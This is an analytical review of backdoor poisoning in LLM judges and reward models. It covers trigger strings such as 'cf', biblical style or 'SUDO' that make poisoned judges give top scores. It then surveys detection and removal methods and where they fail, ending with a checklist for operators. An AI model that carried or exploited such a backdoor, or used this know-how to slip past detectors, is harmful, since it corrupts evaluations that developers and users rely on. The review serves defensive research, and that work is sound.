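The attacker's main difficulty is getting the poisoned judge to score the model that emits the trigger. The best-known rankings rely on people or on a commercial model that the attacker cannot retrain. Fine-tuned open judges are easier to poison, but a company may use one without announcing which judge it chose or which models it will test. An attacker who publishes a poisoned judge would have to hope that someone uses it to score the attacker's model. This is more likely if the attacker already sells to a company and knows how it tests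 suppliers, or if a public competition names its judge in advance.

In the studies discussed here, researchers poisoned the judges and other models themselves, and no study describes an attacker poisoning a judge in actual use. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on two image datasets by searching for websites whose owner and images had both changed. One website in the smaller dataset fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. A similar search for poisoned judges would be harder, because the searchers would not know which trigger to try.

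## Detecting and removing the backdoor

A judge's operator can try to detect triggered answers as they arrive, or change the judge so that the trigger stops working. Tong and colleagues tested three detectors and three removal methods. By their published figures, no detector reliably distinguished triggered answers from clean ones. The best removal method, averaging the weights of two judges, stopped the full-access attack on the point-wise judge but not on the pairwise one.

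### Why judges are hard to protect

Many defences for other language models rewrite the input before it reaches the model. Tong and colleagues rule out paraphrasing and word substitution for judges because they consider such changes unfair to honest candidates. A paraphrase would probably drop "cf" from an answer and turn biblical English into plain English, but it would also change wording that the judge has to assess. For example, one criterion for the photosynthesis answer is whether a non-expert could understand it. If a paraphrasing tool replaced "biochemical reaction" with "process", the candidate would get credit for the tool's work. The tool could also make a good answer worse.

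Their objection applies to scoring the rewritten answer in place of the original. An operator could instead score both versions, count only the original's score, and look more closely when the two scores differ widely. This would flag some honest answers by mistake, but flagging an answer would not change its score.

In trigger inversion, another kind of defence, the defender picks a target label and searches for a string that makes the model output that label when added to almost any text. Tong and colleagues seem too pessimistic in arguing that this cannot work on a judge that writes free text, because nobody can go through all its possible outputs. The attacker only cares about the score, which has five possible values, or two for a pairwise judge, so a defender can ignore the feedback and search for strings that produce a 5.

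A defence also has to cover the instruction and the rubric, since either can carry the trigger.

### Three detectors

ONION, a filter from 2020, looks for words that make a text harder to predict. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates the text's perplexity, a measure of this difficulty. ONION then deletes one word at a time and calculates the perplexity again:

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

Here *p*₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and *p*ᵢ is its perplexity without word *i*. Suppose an answer that starts with "cf" has a perplexity of 60. If deleting "cf" lowers it to 35, then *f* is 25 for that word. Deleting an ordinary word might raise the perplexity to 62, so *f* would be −2. The defender sets a threshold, say 10, and ONION flags any word whose *f* is above it.

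BKI (backdoor keyword identification) uses the judge's internal activations instead. Chen and Dai developed it in 2021 for an older kind of text classifier. It measures how sharply each word changes the activations, adds up each word's changes over the whole test set, and marks the words with the highest totals as suspicious. Both methods normally delete suspicious words, but Tong and colleagues used them only to flag answers.

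The consistency check uses the honest criticism that remains in poisoned records. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, evaluates whether the judge's feedback and score contradict each other.

The table covers the weight-poisoned judge. It gives the share of triggered answers that each method flagged, then the share of clean answers. All the rates are multiples of 1/80, so the researchers probably used 80 answers of each kind.

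| Trigger | ONION | BKI | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 93.75% / 82.5% | 0% / 20% | 26.25% / 77.5% |
| Biblical style | 81.25% / 81.25% | 0% / 20% | 66.25% / 77.5% |
| Sentence structure | 78.75% / 81.25% | 52.5% / 20% | 42.5% / 77.5% |

ONION flagged 93.75% of answers containing the trigger "cf", but this is of little use because it also flagged 82.5% of clean answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained "cf", ONION would flag about 47 of them and about 784 clean ones. Only 6% of the flagged answers would contain the trigger, compared with 5% of all answers. ONION did no better than chance on the other two triggers.

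The length of the answers may explain the false alarms, because a single unusual word is enough to flag an answer. If each ordinary word independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 170-word answer would have an 82% chance of containing at least one that did. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Tong and colleagues report results for only one threshold.

ONION still performed poorly with a stricter threshold in another test. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, set the threshold so that ONION would flag about 5% of clean inputs. It detected between 0% and 9.7% of triggered inputs across five backdoored models. The 9.7% was for a trigger made up of four rare strings, including "cf". The models were chatbots and a coding model rather than judges, but the result is still relevant because ONION examines only the text.

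BKI caught none of the 80 answers containing "cf", which is odd because the method is meant for keywords. Flagging 20% of answers at random would have caught about 16 of them. The paper does not explain the failure. BKI did better when the trigger was a sentence structure, flagging 42 triggered answers and 16 clean ones.

### The consistency check may have worked

The consistency check did worse than guessing. It flagged 21 of the 80 verdicts on answers with "cf" but 62 of the 80 on clean answers. Tong and colleagues conclude that the detector cannot distinguish the two from the feedback and score alone, which they take as a sign that the attack is stealthy.

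The prompt in the paper's appendix suggests another explanation. Under its instructions, the detector should answer "yes" if the feedback contradicts the score and "no" if it does not, but all five worked examples have the opposite answers. In one, the feedback praises an explanation of black holes and gives it a 5, and the answer is "yes". In another, the feedback criticises an account of Egyptian society as dull but still gives it a 5, and the answer is "no".

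If the detector followed the examples and the researchers counted each "yes" as a flag, the published rates are the wrong way round.

| Trigger | Published rates, triggered / clean | Rates if "yes" meant "consistent" |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 26.25% / 77.5% | 73.75% / 22.5% |
| Biblical style | 66.25% / 77.5% | 33.75% / 22.5% |
| Sentence structure | 42.5% / 77.5% | 57.5% / 22.5% |

There are two reasons to favour this reading. Under it, the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate for all three triggers, whereas in the published figures it is lower for all three. It is also hard to believe that 77.5% of ordinary verdicts contradict their own feedback. However, this reading is based only on the printed prompt. The detector may have followed the written instruction, or the researchers may have allowed for the reversed examples when they counted. The detector's saved outputs would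 show whether the reading is correct.

Another weakness of the prompt is that the feedback in its examples still ends with a sentence giving the overall score. A poisoned verdict therefore contains a critique, then "the overall score is 5", then a 5 as the label. The detector could classify this verdict as consistent because the two 5s match. Removing the score sentence before running the detector would leave only the critique to compare with the label.

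A detector with these inverted rates would be too unreliable for single answers but useful for comparing candidates, because the attacker's candidate writes the trigger every time. Over 80 questions, it would flag about 18 verdicts for an honest candidate. It would flag clearly more for a candidate that uses the "cf" trigger (about 59) or the sentence-structure trigger (about 46). It would flag 27 for biblical style, which is too close to 18 to be convincing.

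Filtering the training data this way would probably not be enough. Suppose a developer applied the check to 100,000 records, 10,000 of them poisoned with "cf", and the inverted rates held. Deleting every flagged record would remove 7,375 poisoned records and 20,250 clean ones. The remaining 2,625 poisoned records would still exceed the 1,000 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the poisoning-rate test. The check would also do little against web poisoning, which doesn't alter the scores.

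### Removing the backdoor from the point-wise judge

Tong and colleagues tried to remove the "cf" backdoor in three ways. Example-based prompting gives the judge five worked examples with written reasoning before each new case, without changing its weights. Further clean training continues fine-tuning the judge on unpoisoned records. Merging averages the judge's weights with those of another judge fine-tuned from the same base model.

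Each cell for an access level gives the candidate's mean score and the number of its 80 answers that received a 5.

| Defence | Web poisoning | Malicious annotator | Weight poisoning | Clean agreement under weight poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33; 1 | 2.96; 20 | 4.90; 75 | 45.0% |
| Example-based prompting | 3.24; 10 | 1.59; 0 | 4.65; 60 | 25.0% |
| Further clean training | 2.46; 2 | 1.49; 0 | 2.79; 5 | 35.0% |
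| Merging | 2.38; 1 | 1.60; 0 | 1.62; 0 | 53.8% |

Under weight poisoning, prompting reduced the attack success rate from 93.8% to 75%, further training on clean data to 6.25%, and merging to 0%. With 80 questions, the 95% interval for the merged judge's rate extends to about 5%. The merged judge's mean score of 1.62 is close to the clean judge's 1.51 and GPT-4o-mini's 1.61, so the backdoor no longer seems to raise scores even slightly.

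Prompting is a poor defence against this attack. With it, the judge still gave most of the triggered answers a 5, and its clean agreement fell to 25%. Under web poisoning, the number of 5s rose from one to ten. Further training on clean data was much more effective, but it requires records that the operator knows to be clean, which Tong and colleagues regard as a strong assumption.

All three methods removed the malicious annotator's top scores, but none reduced the effect of web poisoning. Merging left the mean at 2.38, about a point above the clean judge's starting mean, and clean agreement fell from 55% to 35%. The success rate does not show this because it was only 1.25% to begin with. If some of the rise comes from a general change in the judge, weakening the trigger would not remove that part.

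### How merging dilutes a backdoor

If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two judges, the merged weights are:

θ_merged = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

Tong and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the plain average of the two judges' weights. For example, a weight of 0.9 in one judge and 0.3 in the other becomes 0.6 in the merged judge.

Merging can stop a backdoor completely even if it only halves the trigger's effect. As a simplified example, suppose that "cf" adds 6 points of evidence for a score of 5 in judge A, while the answer's poor content subtracts 4. The total is +2, so judge A gives a 5. In judge B, "cf" adds nothing and the content also subtracts 4. In the merged judge, "cf" adds 3 and the content still subtracts 4, so the total is −1 and the judge gives a lower score.

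The same arithmetic shows when merging would fail:

- If "cf" added 10 points in judge A, it would still add 5 after merging, enough to outweigh the content.
- If α were 0.8 instead of 0.5, "cf" would add 4.8 points, and the judge would again give a 5.
- If both judges had the same backdoor, "cf" would add 6 points before and after merging.

Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly, so the example shows only the general idea.

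The last of these cases matters because both merged judges were poisoned. Both had learned to respond to "cf", but the point-wise judge did so by writing a 5 and the pairwise judge by naming the letter of the triggered answer. The pairwise judge may therefore have added little to the merged judge's tendency to write a 5. Two point-wise judges trained on the same poisoned dataset would be more likely to share the whole backdoor, so merging them might not weaken it at all.

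Arora, He and colleagues had already tested merging, which averages the weights of several models, as a backdoor defence on other language tasks in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). Merging suits judges because developers already use it to combine their abilities. Kim, Suk and colleagues, for example, merged point-wise and pairwise judges to get one model that could do both jobs. Merging also takes almost no computing power. However, researchers have since built backdoors that survive it.

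### The pairwise judge

Merging was much less effective on the pairwise judge. The table gives the attacker's wins over Gemma in 80 comparisons. The clean judge gave the attacker 15 to 22 wins, and its clean agreement was 78.75%.

| Defence | Web poisoning | Malicious annotator | Weight poisoning | Clean agreement under weight poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 76 | 53.8% |
| Example-based prompting | 26 | 22 | 75 | 85.0% |
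| Merging | 37 | 10 | 47 | 56.2% |

Under weight poisoning, the attacker still won 47 comparisons (58.8%) after merging, more than twice as many as with the clean judge. The claim in the paper's abstract that merging reduces the success rate to near 0% is therefore true only of the point-wise judge. Under web poisoning, the attacker's wins rose from 25 to 37 after merging, though chance could explain part of the increase.

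The pairwise backdoor may have been too strong for merging to weaken, since it had worked almost every time even at a 1% poisoning rate. The point-wise judge could also have contributed, because it had learned to associate "cf" with quality. Merging the poisoned pairwise judge with a clean one would test this, but Tong and colleagues do not report that experiment.

Prompting left the attacker with 75 wins but raised clean agreement from 53.8% to 85.0%, above the clean judge's figure. An operator who checked only ordinary answers would think the prompt had repaired the judge.

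Tong and colleagues report no removal results for the style and structure triggers, and none for further clean training on the pairwise judge.

### Searching for the trigger by trial

Removing a backdoor is easier if the operator can find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test how well a defender with realistic knowledge can find it. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and can't be sure it contains a backdoor. The models most like a judge are the safety classifiers, which label a harmful prompt "safe" when it contains "pls".

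The most successful method tested tokens one at a time. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They produced strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

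The search was easier than a real defender's would be, because the researchers included the trigger in the list of tokens to test and inserted every token in the position used in training. A random sample of the vocabulary would often miss the trigger, so a defender would have to try every token. Even that would not cover triggers that are phrases or writing styles.

A high success rate also does not prove that a string is the trigger. On one safety classifier, based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. On another, based on OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd. The master keys that fool clean judges would cause similar false hits in a search for a judge's trigger.

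Hughes and colleagues reduced the false hits with a second measurement. They calculate a quantity, σ₁, for how strongly changes in the input affect the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. They then compare its value with and without a candidate string *c*:

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*)

The ratio was 0.80 or less for most of the planted triggers and higher for most of the false hits. The researchers describe the measure for refusal and sentiment, so an operator would have to adapt it to a judge's scores.

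Searching a judge for a trigger token would take a lot of compute. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 answers each requires 3.6 million verdicts, and the judge writes a paragraph of feedback with each one. An operator could first test each token on five weak answers, which requires 120,000 verdicts, then test only the most suspicious tokens on more answers. A trigger as strong as "cf" in the weight-poisoned judge should stand out even with five answers.

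### Training a model to name its own trigger

Shen and colleagues had the poisoned model search for its trigger itself. They used reinforcement learning to train it to guess what might make it misbehave. For each guess, they added the proposed trigger to ten requests and measured the share *E* that produced the bad behaviour. The reward also depends on *L*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for shorter guesses:

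reward = (*E* + *E* × *L*) / 2

A one-token guess that always works gets the full reward of 1. A 20-token guess that always works gets about 0.76, because *L* is then 0.525. A guess that never works gets 0, even if it is short.

In one run, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", then a longer string containing "SUDO", and finally the correct trigger, "SUDO". Across five backdoors, the overlap between guesses and real triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.008 before this training and between 0.54 and 1 after it.

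They then fine-tuned each poisoned model to behave well when the recovered triggers were present. The attacks' success rates fell from 54–100% to 0–5.1%. In the worst case, the fine-tuning lowered a model's score by 16 points on a test of whether it refuses harmless requests. Used as a filter instead, the recovered triggers separated triggered inputs from clean ones with 89–100% accuracy.

None of the five models was a judge, but one could adapt the method by defining *E* as the share of weak answers whose scores rise to 5. The method might then find a master key instead of the planted trigger. Similarly, the coding model produced many natural phrases that led to insecure code but were not the trigger.

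The defender also needs the poisoned training data. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained each model on this data with the questions and answers swapped, and a model trained without this step did not learn to name its trigger. The method is therefore better suited to a developer who trained a judge on somebody else's data than to a user who downloaded a finished judge.

### Suppressing the backdoor inside a reward model

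Only one of the newer methods here has a published test on a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested it on the 7-billion-parameter model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned with "SUDO" in 10% of the data. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A trigger that slightly changes thousands of activations may show up clearly in a few of these features.

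The researchers first trained a small classifier to recognise pairs of replies whose order the trigger had reversed. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, the classifier was right 54.3% of the time using the ordinary activations, only slightly better than chance, and 92.7% of the time using the autoencoder's features. On questions about facts, the figures were 88.7% and 99.3%.

They then tried to correct the reward model without retraining it. In feature steering, they found the features that the trigger activates most and suppressed them whenever the model scored a reply. In residual correction, they trained a small extra component to adjust the final reward. The table gives the share of reversed preferences that each method corrected, followed by the share of correct preferences on ordinary pairs that it kept.

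| Method | Harmlessness | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with ordinary activations | 0.8%; 98.1% | 2.0%; 90.0% |
| Feature steering with the autoencoder | 95.1%; 95.6% | 95.5%; 94.0% |
| Residual correction | 21.3%; 97.7% | 91.5%; 99.5% |

Feature steering reversed nearly all of the damage but made ordinary verdicts slightly worse. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the reversal to the trigger being concentrated in a few features. Residual correction worked much less well on the harmlessness pairs, so a good result on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

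The main limitation is that the researchers chose the features by comparing inputs with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. An operator who knows it could delete it from the inputs or train the judge to ignore it. The method would be more useful if features found with one backdoor also worked on an unknown one.

### Do different backdoors share the same features?

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) presents some evidence that different backdoors change some of the same features inside a model. The researchers planted several backdoors in the open model Qwen3-8B and compared the features of the clean and poisoned versions on the same triggered prompts. Five features were each among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors used in this search. The researchers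 then suppressed these five features in models with four other backdoors.

Suppressing one feature cut the attack's success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model mislabel the sentiment of a text, by 79% for one that produced harmful advice, and by 44% for one that caused refusals. Suppressing a different feature stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. The largest reduction was 42% for a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing weights directly.

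Sentiment labelling is the closest of these tasks to judging, so the 96% is encouraging. But the operator would have to know which of the five features to suppress, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that by testing each one on prompts that contained the trigger. They published no steering results for a judge.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

If backdoors with the same purpose work in similar ways inside a model, a defender could weaken an unknown one by practising on a known one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first measured how similarly different triggers change a model's activations when all of them make it comply with harmful requests. A similarity of 1 means that two triggers shift the activations in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1 between triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to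 0.8 between a rare word and a style or sentence structure. Part of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar outputs.

In one defence, the defender chooses a trigger, trains the model to misbehave whenever that trigger is present, and then trains it to behave well when the trigger is present. The defender never needs to see the attacker's trigger.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for three hidden triggers. The baseline is ordinary safety training, which fine-tunes the model on refusals without planting a second backdoor. The researchers tested 99 harmful requests and counted any reply other than a refusal as a success.

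| Hidden trigger | No defence | Ordinary safety training | Second backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The style result is the most interesting for judges, because a defender who planted a simple word, "BadMagic", also weakened the style trigger, which has no fixed wording. That trigger still succeeded 59% to 92% of the time against four other defences, which included setting half of the added weights to zero and storing the weights less precisely.

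Other evidence suggests that deleting weights is a crude remedy. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from their backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that stopped the models from refusing requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When they deleted 90% of the weights, backdoors that changed the models' tone became more effective.

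Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence on a judge, but it should be easy to adapt. The operator would invent a word, train the judge to give a 5 to weak answers containing it, then train the judge on similar answers with their correct scores. One of their tests used a backdoor that makes the model start its reply with a fixed insult, which is more like a fixed score than the harmful requests are. The defence cut that backdoor's success rate to 3% or less for all three types of trigger.

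The defender has to know the attacker's goal, because a dummy backdoor for the insult did not reliably remove one for harmful requests. For a judge, the likely goals are few: a top score, a bottom score, or a win in a comparison. The defender might need a separate dummy backdoor for each.

The defence can also make the model slightly worse. When the researchers applied it to a finished Mistral-7B model, its MT Bench score fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and designed a backdoor to work differently from the dummy one.

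### Checks a judge's operator can make

The cheapest checks need only the answers and the judge's verdicts. The later ones need access to the weights.

1. **Score a sample of answers with a judge from another developer.** GPT-4o-mini's mean score was more than three points below the weight-poisoned judge's, but less than one point below the web-poisoned judge's. A gap of less than a point can also arise between honest judges, so this check is best at catching strong attacks.

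2. **Look for wording that one candidate uses in nearly every answer and the others hardly use at all.** ONION failed because it examined each answer separately. A candidate that always writes "cf" is easy to spot across 80 answers. The operator can then remove the string, or rewrite the answer if the suspected trigger is a style, and see whether the score falls. Running the same test on a clean copy of the judge, if there is one, shows whether the string is a planted trigger or a master key.

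3. **Count how often each candidate's scores contradict the feedback.** The operator should remove the sentence that states the score and make sure that any worked examples match the instruction. If the inverted reading of the published rates is right, about 59 of 80 verdicts would look inconsistent for a candidate that writes "cf", compared with 18 for an honest one.

4. **Insert single tokens into a few weak answers before using a downloaded judge.** Trial of this kind put the real trigger first in half of the *ToxScreen* combinations. It will not find a style, and an operator should expect some hits that nobody planted.

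5. **Retrain or merge a judge that fails these checks.** Further training on trusted records cut the number of 5s from 75 to 5, and merging cut it to none. The second judge in a merge should come from the same base model but from different training data, so that the two are less likely to share a backdoor.

6. **Test the repaired judge with the suspected trigger, in both point-wise and pairwise mode.** Merging stopped the point-wise attack but left the attacker with 47 of 80 pairwise wins. Good verdicts on ordinary answers are not enough, since the prompted pairwise judge reached 85% clean agreement and still chose the attacker's answer 75 times out of 80.
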